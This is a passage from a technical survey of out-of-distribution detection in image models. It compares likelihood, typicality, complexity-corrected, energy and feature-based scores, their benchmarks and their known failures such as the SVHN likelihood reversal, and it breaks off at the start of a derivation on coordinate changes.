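# Likelihood, gradient and feature scores for out-of-distribution detection: what the evidence shows

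## The detection problem, the families of score and how they are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Without OOD detection, a classifier with ten animal classes has to label a photograph of a car as one of the ten, and it often does so with high confidence. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the same failure in medicine leads to serious misdiagnosis of unknown diseases.

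Nearly every detector combines a scoring function S, which turns an input x into one number, with a threshold γ. It accepts x if S(x) ≥ γ and rejects it otherwise. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) use this rule in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* and choose γ so that the detector accepts a high fraction of in-distribution (ID) data, for example 95%. Choosing γ this way requires only ID data, so the hard part is designing the score. The usual convention is that a higher score means the input looks more like the training data, though some papers flip the sign.

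Lu and colleagues divide the methods by whether they allow changes to training. A post-hoc detector computes a score from an already trained network. Most of the debate about gradients and features concerns post-hoc detectors, which makes the scores easier to compare because two of them can run on exactly the same network.

### New classes and new styles

"A different distribution" is a broad phrase, and researchers have had to narrow it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates two kinds of change. Under semantic shift, the classes are new, as when a bicycle appears and the training set had none. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images change, as when the camera starts being used at night. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images P(x) that leaves the labelling rule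 P(y|x) the same, and semantic shift as the appearance of labels that had zero probability in training.

In standard benchmarks, a detector should flag only new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, counts a blurred dog as ID because it is still a dog and the classifier ought to label it. But real test sets seldom separate a change of class from a change in image appearance (covariate shift). SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, differs from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 in both content and low-level image statistics, so a detector can do well by reacting to the statistics alone. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reported that the leading detectors of the time relied heavily on covariate shift and easily mistook ID images in a changed style for OOD.

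Researchers also grade OOD data by difficulty, from near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, to far-OOD data, which plainly do not. *COOkeD* (2025) defines the terms using the two axes, with near-OOD data having only new classes and far-OOD data having both new classes and a marked change of appearance. The CIFAR-10 benchmark in OpenOOD roughly follows this definition. Its near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, and its far-OOD sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), SVHN, textures and scenes. On ImageNet-1K, a photograph collection with a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate near-OOD from far-OOD by meaning, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how well detectors did on them. Near-OOD data are therefore harder on ImageNet because of how the groups were defined.

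### The models underneath

An image classifier passes its input through many layers. The last layer is linear, and the vector it receives is called the penultimate feature. It maps this vector to one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The trained network as a whole is called the backbone. Common backbones are ResNets, which are built from convolutions, and vision transformers.

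A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs and needs no class labels. A normalising flow is a chain of invertible transformations between images and simple random noise, and the change-of-variables formula gives the exact log-likelihood of any image. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from the values before it and multiplies the conditional probabilities to get an exact likelihood. A variational autoencoder compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. Computing its likelihood would require integrating over all possible codes, so it provides only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). A diffusion model learns to remove noise in many small steps. Its usual likelihood objective is also a bound, though some variants allow a numerical estimate of the likelihood itself.

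Practice is looser than this. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) plotted the log-likelihood of one step of their diffusion models' process, from a slightly noisy image to the clean one. So a "likelihood" result for a flow and one for a diffusion model may concern different quantities.

### Three families of score and a common baseline

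A likelihood score is the log-likelihood that a generative model assigns to an input, S(x) = log p(x), and a low value suggests that the input is OOD. The idea is old, and its well-known flaw is that several kinds of generative model assign a higher likelihood to some OOD datasets than to their own training data. A variant, the typicality score, measures how far log p(x) lies from its average on ID data, in either direction.

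Feature scores measure how far an image's feature vector, usually taken from the network's penultimate layer, lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance uses class means and a covariance matrix, while other methods store a bank of training features and look up the nearest neighbours. All of them need statistics from the training set. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) group the detectors they compare by such requirements, because a practitioner who has only the trained network cannot supply a feature bank.

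For a single input, a gradient score takes the derivative of a loss with respect to the network's parameters and uses its size or direction. Dauncey and colleagues give the intuition for generative models that, after training, the gradient should be close to zero on familiar data and large on unfamiliar data, so a large gradient suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. In GradNorm, the classifier score of Huang and colleagues, the loss is the divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax output, and a large gradient suggests ID data. Whether a high score indicates ID or out-of-distribution data therefore depends on the loss. Some work instead differentiates with respect to the input pixels, as *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) does for one of its scores.

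Almost every paper on classifiers compares its method with output scores, which need only the logits. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. With fᵢ(x) for the logit of class i,

MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that a classifier's top probability is a poor measure of confidence. In their example, a digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score was still useful for ranking inputs because real digits tended to score even higher.

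Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T),

where the temperature T is usually 1. Low energy indicates ID data, so the detector uses −E(x). At T = 1 the two scores obey a simple identity, log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ(x). The softmax score thus subtracts out the overall height of the logits, which the energy score keeps. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image on the same classifier. The softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99, practically a tie, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity, those two energies are almost exactly the two largest logits.

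### Why energy is not the likelihood of the input

The energy formula can be read as a density. Grathwohl and colleagues observed that any classifier's logits define p(x) = Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z, so log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. Nobody can compute the normaliser Z, an integral over all possible images, but it is the same for every input. Leaving it out therefore does not change the ranking, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes. Liu and colleagues go further and call the energy score "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs".

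Ordinary classifier training does not make the energy a measure of an image's probability, because adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes the energy but not the loss. If a two-class network gives an image the logits 4 and 1, the top softmax probability is 0.953 and the energy is −4.05. Adding 5 to both logits lowers the energy to −9.05 but leaves the softmax probability and the loss unchanged. The constant could be different for every image, so infinitely many networks can have the same predictions but completely different energy rankings of which images are "probable". Liu and colleagues correctly argue that training pushes down the energy of the correct class, but the same gradient raises the energies of the other classes by an equal total. To obtain an actual density, Grathwohl and colleagues had to add a second training objective and a sampling procedure.

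More recent work treats the free constant as a practical problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes a method that restrains the size and sum of the logits during training for this reason, and *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy, since some classes receive large logits whatever the input. The success or failure of energy is therefore weak evidence about likelihood scores, though this doesn't make energy a bad score.

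### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. For example, if four ID inputs score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four OOD inputs score 5, 4, 2 and 1, there are 16 ID-OOD pairs. The ID inputs scoring 9, 7 and 6 are each higher than all four OOD inputs, and the one scoring 3 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Many papers report AUROC multiplied by 100.

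FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID inputs, the detector must accept all of them, so the threshold drops to 3, the OOD inputs scoring 5 and 4 pass, and FPR95 is 50%. The few lowest-scoring ID inputs determine the threshold. If the score of 3 had been 0, AUROC would fall only to 0.75, but FPR95 would jump to 100%. One measure can also improve while the other worsens. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with SVHN as OOD data, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59% but AUROC worsened from 91.89% to 90.96%.

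The measure also depends on which inputs count as positives, which is easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their version is the share of ID inputs rejected by a detector that catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, the same scores give 25% under this convention. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order. Swapping the groups in the example gives an AUROC of 0.125. Grathwohl and colleagues report an extreme case in which Glow, a normalising flow trained on CIFAR-10, reached an AUROC of only 0.05 against SVHN with its log-likelihood. In a random pair of one image from each dataset, the model gave the SVHN house number the higher likelihood about 95% of the time. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.95, but it would lower the same model's AUROC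 against CelebA, a set of faces, from 0.57 to 0.43. The better sign depends on the OOD data, which nobody knows in advance. A score with an AUROC of 0.5 can still contain useful information. If half the OOD inputs score far above all the ID data and half far below, the AUROC is about 0.5, but distance from the average ID score would separate the groups perfectly.

The same experiments bear on the energy question because they include a network that Grathwohl and colleagues had trained as a density. Against SVHN, it reached 0.67 with its log-density and 0.89 with its maximum softmax probability, so the density was the weaker score on that pair even after the extra training.

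### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The backbone matters at least as much as the score. Huang and colleagues tested the energy score on two ImageNet-trained networks with the same four OOD datasets. Its average FPR95 was 71.03% on a ResNetv2-101 and 51.29% on a DenseNet-121. This difference of almost 20 points is larger than the 18-point gain that Liu and colleagues reported for energy over softmax on CIFAR-10.

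A gradient score can therefore be compared with a likelihood score inside one generative model, and with a feature score inside one classifier. Comparing a flow's likelihood with a ResNet's features compares two models, only one of which had class labels, at least as much as it compares two scores. Generative models also have settings of their own that can affect the results. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector built on a diffusion model can look better merely because it had a better-matched checkpoint, different input scaling, different noise levels or more passes through the network per image, and it keeps all of these the same across detectors.

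The OOD test data also need checking for images that overlap with the in-distribution data. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet that overlapped with CIFAR. A detector that accepts such an image is arguably right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), cleaning eleven OOD test sets lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

Tuning can also inflate a detector's results. Several early detectors had their free constants tuned on samples of the test data, including OOD images. OpenOOD now supplies separate validation images from other classes. Lee and Kang fitted a linear map on the feature vector to tell ID from OOD images, then tested it on unseen images from an OOD dataset used in the fit and on a dataset left out of it. On ImageNet, the average AUROC was 98.91 for the dataset used in the fit and 91.65 for the one left out. On CIFAR-100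 it dropped from 94.51 to 74.70, below the 80.84 of a score with no fitting. The map had learned to recognise particular datasets, but a single constant chosen on OpenOOD's validation set showed no such inflation, so light tuning seems safe. Tuning on OOD data may also be unnecessary, since *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports generally comparable, and sometimes better, results from tuning on ID data alone.

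Smaller choices, such as which layer a score uses, can matter as well. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) applied the Mahalanobis score to skin images with ink marks, one layer of a ResNet-18 at a time. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black at most layers, but some settings reversed the result. A score computed at a poorly chosen layer is a weak baseline. The only feature score that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline, a Mahalanobis score, had an AUROC of 46.33 on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. That is worse than chance, so beating it shows little about feature scores in general.

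### Proofs, inventors' experiments, benchmarks and ablations

The energy score has been studied with every kind of evidence, so it is a useful example of what each can show. The theoretical argument for it is a derivation that holds if the sum over the logits behaves as a density, which ordinary training does not ensure. A proof can rule things out or explain a pattern, but researchers still have to check its premises on trained networks.

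In an experiment by Liu and colleagues on one CIFAR-10 network, the score reduced average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised average AUROC by only about one point. Inventors of a score choose the backbone, datasets and competing scores for their tests, so a result like this shows what is possible under those choices.

OpenOOD, an independent benchmark, tests whether the advantage holds in other settings. On its CIFAR-10 networks, the energy score had an AUROC of 87.58 on near-OOD data and 91.21 on far-OOD data, against 88.03 and 90.73 for maximum softmax probability. These differences are about as large as the spread between training runs. On ImageNet-1K, energy led clearly on far-OOD data, 89.47 to 85.23, but did not lead on near-OOD data. These results do not explain why a score works, and they apply only to the backbones and datasets tested.

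Explaining why a score works requires an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of the method and measures what is lost. For the energy score, the obvious ablation is to keep only the largest logit instead of summing over all classes. OpenOOD includes this as a separate method. On ImageNet-1K it reached 76.46 on near-OOD and 89.57 on far-OOD data, compared with 75.89 and 89.47 for the full energy score. The sum over all classes, which makes energy resemble a density, did not improve the results there.

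## Experiments on likelihood scores in generative models

The likelihood score grew out of a practical problem with neural networks in industry, which Bishop described in 1994 in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. It was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, because it might receive inputs unlike its training data. Bishop proposed fitting a density model p(x) to the training inputs and distrusting the network wherever log p(x) falls below a threshold. A density has to integrate to one, so a model that assigns high density to its training data should have little left for other inputs.

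For a long time, nobody could fit a good density model to photographs. Flows and autoregressive models made this possible in the 2010s, but Bishop's idea of detecting out-of-distribution inputs by their low density then failed on pairs of datasets that people can easily tell apart.

### House numbers that outscore the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood it assigned to unseen CIFAR-10 images and to SVHN house numbers of the same size. They repeated the experiment with Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) in place of CIFAR-10 and MNIST digits in place of SVHN. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of input values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

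The unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.389. An image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, so the unfamiliar SVHN images took about 3,300 fewer bits each, which means the model gave them higher likelihoods. Overfitting cannot explain this gap, because the CIFAR-10 training images averaged 3.386 bits per dimension, only about 240 bits per image fewer than the unseen ones. On the greyscale pair, the clothing images averaged 2.958 bits per dimension and the digits 1.833, a gap of about 880 bits per image of 784 values.

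Histograms showed that the whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods had shifted, so a few extreme images did not explain the result. Models trained on CelebA faces also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CelebA. A model trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN and, by a smaller margin, to both CIFAR sets than to ImageNet. An autoregressive model (PixelCNN) and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way as Glow. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood.

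Nalisnick and colleagues tried several ways to remove SVHN's likelihood advantage. Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. The most likely cause seemed to be the term in a flow's likelihood that accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around an image, because it alone explained SVHN's advantage. They therefore trained a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, but SVHN still had higher likelihoods.

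Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. If the log-density curves downward around that shared average x₀, images closer to the average get higher values whatever they depict. A second-order expansion around x₀ gives

E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR[log p] ≈ ½ Tr{ H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR) },

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀ and each Σ is the covariance matrix of a dataset's pixel values. Negative curvature times a negative difference in variance is positive, so SVHN wins. For the constant-volume Glow, the right-hand side becomes

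(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ².

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the flow's noise distribution. Squares cannot be negative, so no setting of the weights reverses the sign.

This is a crude approximation, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes equal means and ignores correlations between pixels, which are strong in any photograph. But it implies that pulling an image's pixels towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, should raise the likelihood. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the likelihood rose for both.

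### Replications, and a likelihood from one denoising step

The reversal is one of the better replicated findings in this field. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained their own Glow model and a newer autoregressive model, PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083 for both models.

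Dauncey and colleagues extended the test to diffusion models. They trained a Glow model and a diffusion model on each of four image datasets and evaluated every model on all four test sets. The choice of training data had surprisingly little effect on how the datasets ranked by likelihood. For the diffusion model, however, the likelihood covers only the last denoising step.

The choice of step probably matters. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects the low-noise terms of the diffusion likelihood bound. Dauncey and colleagues tested the last step, which is the lowest-noise term and so the one where we would most expect a reversal. Their result is good evidence about that term but weaker evidence about the whole bound.

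### Subtracting what is easy to predict

Serrà and colleagues found that a single property of an image, its simplicity, predicts its likelihood. They took images of random noise and averaged them over blocks of increasing size until each image was one flat colour. The likelihood rose at every step. To measure complexity, they then compressed images from 12 datasets with ordinary lossless compressors. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was −0.90 or stronger with every compressor.

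This suggests a correction. Let L(x) be the compressed size of an image in bits, divided by its number of values d. The corrected score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x),

and here a high value suggests OOD data. A compressor is implicitly a probability model that assigns probability 2^(−size) to a file, so S compares a specialist model with a generalist one. A flat image costs the specialist few bits, but it costs the generalist even fewer, and the difference gives the image away.

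The table gives AUROCs from Serrà and colleagues for models trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided score is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the ID average.

| Model | OOD data | Likelihood | Compressed size alone | Two-sided likelihood | Complexity-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Glow | CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
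| Glow | CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| Glow | Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.548 | 0.585 | 0.716 |
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.832 | 0.929 |
| PixelCNN++ | CelebA | 0.624 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.776 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.483 | 0.540 | 0.535 |
| PixelCNN++ | Tiny ImageNet | 0.642 | 0.548 | 0.544 | 0.589 |

Compressed file size detects SVHN about as badly as a deep generative model does, which supports the complexity account. The correction fixes SVHN detection on both models. It helps much less on near-OOD data, and it makes Tiny ImageNet detection worse on PixelCNN++.

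The CIFAR-100 figure for Glow also overstates how well the method works. Serrà and colleagues used training images as the ID data, and with Glow the method scored 0.618 even at separating these from unseen CIFAR-10 images, where an ideal detector would score 0.5. Much of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect the difference between images the model trained on and images it did not.

The score has no constants to tune, but it requires choosing a compressor. With a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Model size also mattered. Against SVHN, a smaller Glow reached 0.765 and the full one 0.950.

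Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, subtract the likelihood of a second generative model instead of a file size. Their work began with genomics, where a classifier of bacterial DNA will inevitably encounter uncatalogued species. The likelihood of a recurrent network trained on known bacteria separated known from new bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. This likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C bases in a sequence, which varies widely between bacteria and is a weak indicator of whether a species is new.

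Their method assumes that every input has a background part, such as the overall base composition or the black border around a digit, and a semantic part that is specific to the training classes. To isolate the background, they corrupt the training data by replacing a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%, and train a second model of the same architecture on the result. The corruption destroys the semantic patterns but leaves the general statistics mostly intact. The score is

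LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x),

with θ for the normal model and θ₀ for the background model. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels. Serrà and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.997 for this ratio on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.912 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate using OOD validation data (letters for the digit test and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN test). They also report that simulated OOD data can work. Still, greyscale CIFAR-10 is fairly helpful for choosing the rate if the test set will be simple images.

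There is also a more basic limit. *Resultant* (2024) measures a score by the gap between its ID average and its OOD average. Subtracting log p_θ₀ changes that gap by

E_OOD[log p_θ₀(x)] − E_ID[log p_θ₀(x)],

which is positive only if the background model gives the OOD data a higher likelihood. So the ratio widens the gap when the OOD data are simpler than the training data, as with SVHN, and narrows it when they are more complex. A narrower gap between averages does not always mean a lower AUROC, because the subtraction can also reduce the spread within each group. But it does mean that the improvement on SVHN is no guarantee of improvement elsewhere.

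### Typicality: why the most likely image is never drawn

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high density to images of house numbers but never generates them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) started from this observation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In many dimensions, a region can have high density and still have a low probability of being sampled. For example, a high-dimensional Gaussian has its highest density at the mean, but its samples almost never fall near there.

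A Gaussian in d dimensions with mean zero and standard deviation 1 in every direction has a log-density of a constant minus r²/2 at distance r from the mean, so its density peaks at the mean. The chance of drawing a sample at distance r is proportional to the density there times the amount of space at that distance, which grows as r^(d−1). The product r^(d−1) · e^(−r²/2) is largest at r = √(d−1). For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the mean.

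The log-density at the Gaussian's mean is d/2 = 1,536 natural-log units above that of a typical sample. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of only about 39, so the point at the mean scores about 39 standard deviations higher than a typical sample. Bishop's threshold would accept this point. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian that is centred on a plain grey image but never produces samples that look plain grey.

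The remedy is to reject inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. For a batch of M inputs, the test statistic is

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σₘ [−log p(xₘ)] − Ĥ |,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training data, an estimate of the model's entropy. The test calls the batch OOD if ε̂ exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues drew 50 batches with replacement from held-out ID data and took the 99th percentile of their ε̂ values. With M = 1 this becomes the typicality score for a single input, |log p(x) + Ĥ|. For the Gaussian with standard deviation σ it works out to ½ |d − r²/σ²|, which is zero exactly on the shell.

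Batches make the test much stronger. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected 42% of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten, while wrongly rejecting about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. This is useful only if the inputs arrive in groups from one source, and most applications have to judge a single image. The two-sided column in the table above is the single-image version. It does well on SVHN but falls below chance on CelebA with both models, because the likelihoods of the faces lie closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10 images do. (Serrà and colleagues also list a "typicality test" at 0.420 for SVHN among their AUROCs. That figure is the 42% rejection rate for batches of two, so it isn't an AUROC at all.)

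Two experimental results weaken the theoretical explanation for the typicality test. First, an ordinary t-test on the log-likelihoods rejected 44% of SVHN batches of two, about the same as the typicality test. Second, the theory requires the model's own entropy, but estimating it from the model's samples worked badly. With a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and batches of 25 from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, the test rejected 100% of batches when the entropy estimate Ĥ came from the training images and 0% when it came from samples. The test's benefit seems to come from using both tails of the likelihood, and very little from the model's actual typical set.

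The test fails whenever ID and OOD data have the same average log-likelihood. It uses only log p(x) from each input, so ε̂ shrinks towards zero for both groups as the batch grows. Larger batches then strengthen the wrong conclusion that the OOD data are ID. Nalisnick and colleagues found this problem with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All the likelihood histograms peaked at nearly the same value, and ε̂ was even smaller for the OOD data than for unseen CelebA faces. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at M = 150.

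Overlap also depends on the model. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the typicality test rejected 99% of NotMNIST batches of two with a variational autoencoder, 8% with Glow and 1% with PixelCNN. With PixelCNN, the rate was still 1% for batches of 25. An advantage for typicality on one architecture may therefore not hold on another.

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) generalises typicality to any statistic that a model provides. The method computes several statistics T₁(x), …, T_k(x) for every training image, fits a simple density or a one-class boundary to their values, and flags a new input if its values are rare. With a kernel density estimate q, it rejects x when q(T₁(x), …, T_k(x)) is small. Typicality is close to the special case with log p(x) as the only statistic. Further statistics can separate groups whose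 likelihoods overlap, but only if their values differ between the groups, and the method provides no way to find such statistics. Dauncey and colleagues later used layer-wise gradient norms as the statistics, with typicality as a baseline.

### Thin regions with high density

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) explains the reversal with local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data around a point can vary. For example, a flat sheet of paper has a local intrinsic dimension of two, even though the room it is in has three dimensions. Simple images can vary in fewer directions than complex images, so they lie near lower-dimensional surfaces.

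Probability is density times volume, and simple images occupy a thin region with almost no volume. A model can therefore give these images an enormous density but the region a negligible probability, which is why it never generates them. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, all MNIST digits fit inside a set of smooth images whose volume is 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the whole space. If a model assigned that set a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰, its average density there would still be 10⁶⁶ times that of a uniform distribution.

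As a remedy, Kamkari and colleagues pair the likelihood with an estimate of local intrinsic dimension from the same model, and count an input as ID only if both are high. This rejects house-number images for their low dimension and noisy images for their low likelihood. They report results that match or surpass the best existing methods on the same flows and diffusion models. Their account fits both the complexity results and the typicality argument, and I would call it the most complete explanation of the SVHN case if it also helped with near-OOD data. When the unfamiliar images are about as complex as the familiar ones, neither score separates them.

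### Ensembles and autoencoders

Another group of corrections drops the question of simplicity and looks at how stable a likelihood is. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) trains several generative models independently and scores an input by

WAIC(x) = E[log p(x)] − Var[log p(x)],

with the mean and variance taken over the models. The models have all seen the same training data and should agree there, so a large variance suggests unfamiliar input. In the comparison by Serrà and colleagues, its reported AUROCs on CIFAR-10 are the best of any generative method, at 1.000 against SVHN and 0.997 against CelebA. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST it reached only 0.766.

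The SVHN result has not replicated well. Nalisnick and colleagues computed the score with five of their own Glow models and found that the SVHN values overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or lay above them, so the score could not single out SVHN as OOD. They changed the optimiser and the stopping rule to match the original and got the same outcome. These results don't show which implementation is unusual, but a score that depends on unidentified implementation details is hard to rely on.

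Variational autoencoders needed corrections of their own. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, observed that many of the existing methods fail on them. An autoencoder's encoder has learned to produce good codes for the training data in a single pass. Likelihood regret measures how much better the code for one particular image could be:

LR(x) = max_q ELBO(x; q) − ELBO(x; q_encoder),

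where q is the distribution over codes and the decoder stays fixed. For a familiar image the encoder's code is already close to the best one, so the regret is small. For an unfamiliar image there is more to gain. Xiao and colleagues report the best overall detection among the methods they tried on autoencoders. The price is a separate optimisation for every test image, and the score has no meaning for a flow or an autoregressive model, which has no approximate encoder to improve.

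*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) uses autoencoders with several layers of codes, where the lower layers hold fine detail and the upper ones broad content. The method computes the likelihood bound twice, once with all codes taken from the image and once with the lowest k layers regenerated from the layers above, and uses the difference, ELBO(x) − ELBO^{>k}(x), as the score. If the upper layers describe the image well, regenerating the detail lowers the bound only slightly. A large difference means that only the low-level codes could account for the image, which suggests OOD data. Dauncey and colleagues point out that background corrections like this one limit the models or types of data a method can be applied to, and this one requires a hierarchy of codes.

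### Diffusion detectors and the retreat from likelihood

Most recent work on generative detectors uses diffusion models, but only some of it still uses the likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* uses a likelihood-based ratio that corrects for complexity, and reports results comparable to the best generative methods of 2023. Earlier diffusion detectors relied on reconstruction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that even an exact diffusion likelihood has the same limitations as other likelihood scores.

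A reconstruction detector adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. This error is still related to likelihood, because the usual diffusion likelihood bound is largely a weighted sum of denoising errors. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses the error of a single denoising step and examines its correlation with the true negative log-likelihood on artificial data. It reports matching or beating older detectors on three anomaly benchmarks, KDDCUP, KDDCUP-Rev and Arrhythmia. None of these benchmarks consists of images, so the result provides little evidence about the SVHN problem.

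*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) points out that reconstruction can also fail on images, because a diffusion model may reconstruct OOD images as well as ID images, or better. It therefore also measures how sensitive the network's intermediate features are during denoising, and reports an average AUROC about 6 points above the strongest baselines.

Other detectors use the shape of the density around an image instead of its value at the image. *EigenScore* (2025) estimates how widely the plausible clean versions of a noisy image vary by summing the largest eigenvalues of their covariance over several noise levels. Barkley (2025), in *SCOPED*, combines the size of the log-density's gradient with the gradient's rate of change. These derivatives are with respect to the image, so *SCOPED* is not a parameter-gradient score. Barkley then fits a kernel density to the resulting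 values on ID data, much as Morningstar and colleagues did with their statistics. *SCOPED* needs as little as one forward pass and one derivative computation per image. All these gains come from the inventors' own comparisons.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the likelihood is the optimal score if the OOD data are uniformly distributed. In pixel space, uniformly distributed images are random noise, which the plain likelihood already detects. Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.000 against noise on both of their models. The likelihood fails on images of house numbers and faces, which are nothing like uniform noise, so the theorem gives little reason to trust it there. Järve and colleagues therefore moved the density model from pixels to the features of a trained ResNet-18, to test whether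 the failures come from the likelihood itself or from computing it in pixel space.

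## Mathematical results on densities and their gradients

Part of the case against computing densities in pixel space is mathematical rather than experimental. A density is probability per unit of volume, so describing the same images in other coordinates changes the densities by changing the volumes.

### How a change of coordinates changes a density

Let g be an invertible map that turns an input x into another description of it, z = g(x). In one dimension, a short interval of length dx around x becomes an interval of length |g′(x)| dx around z. Both intervals contain the same inputs, so they must have the same probability:

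p_Z(z) · |g′(x)| dx = p_X(x) dx.

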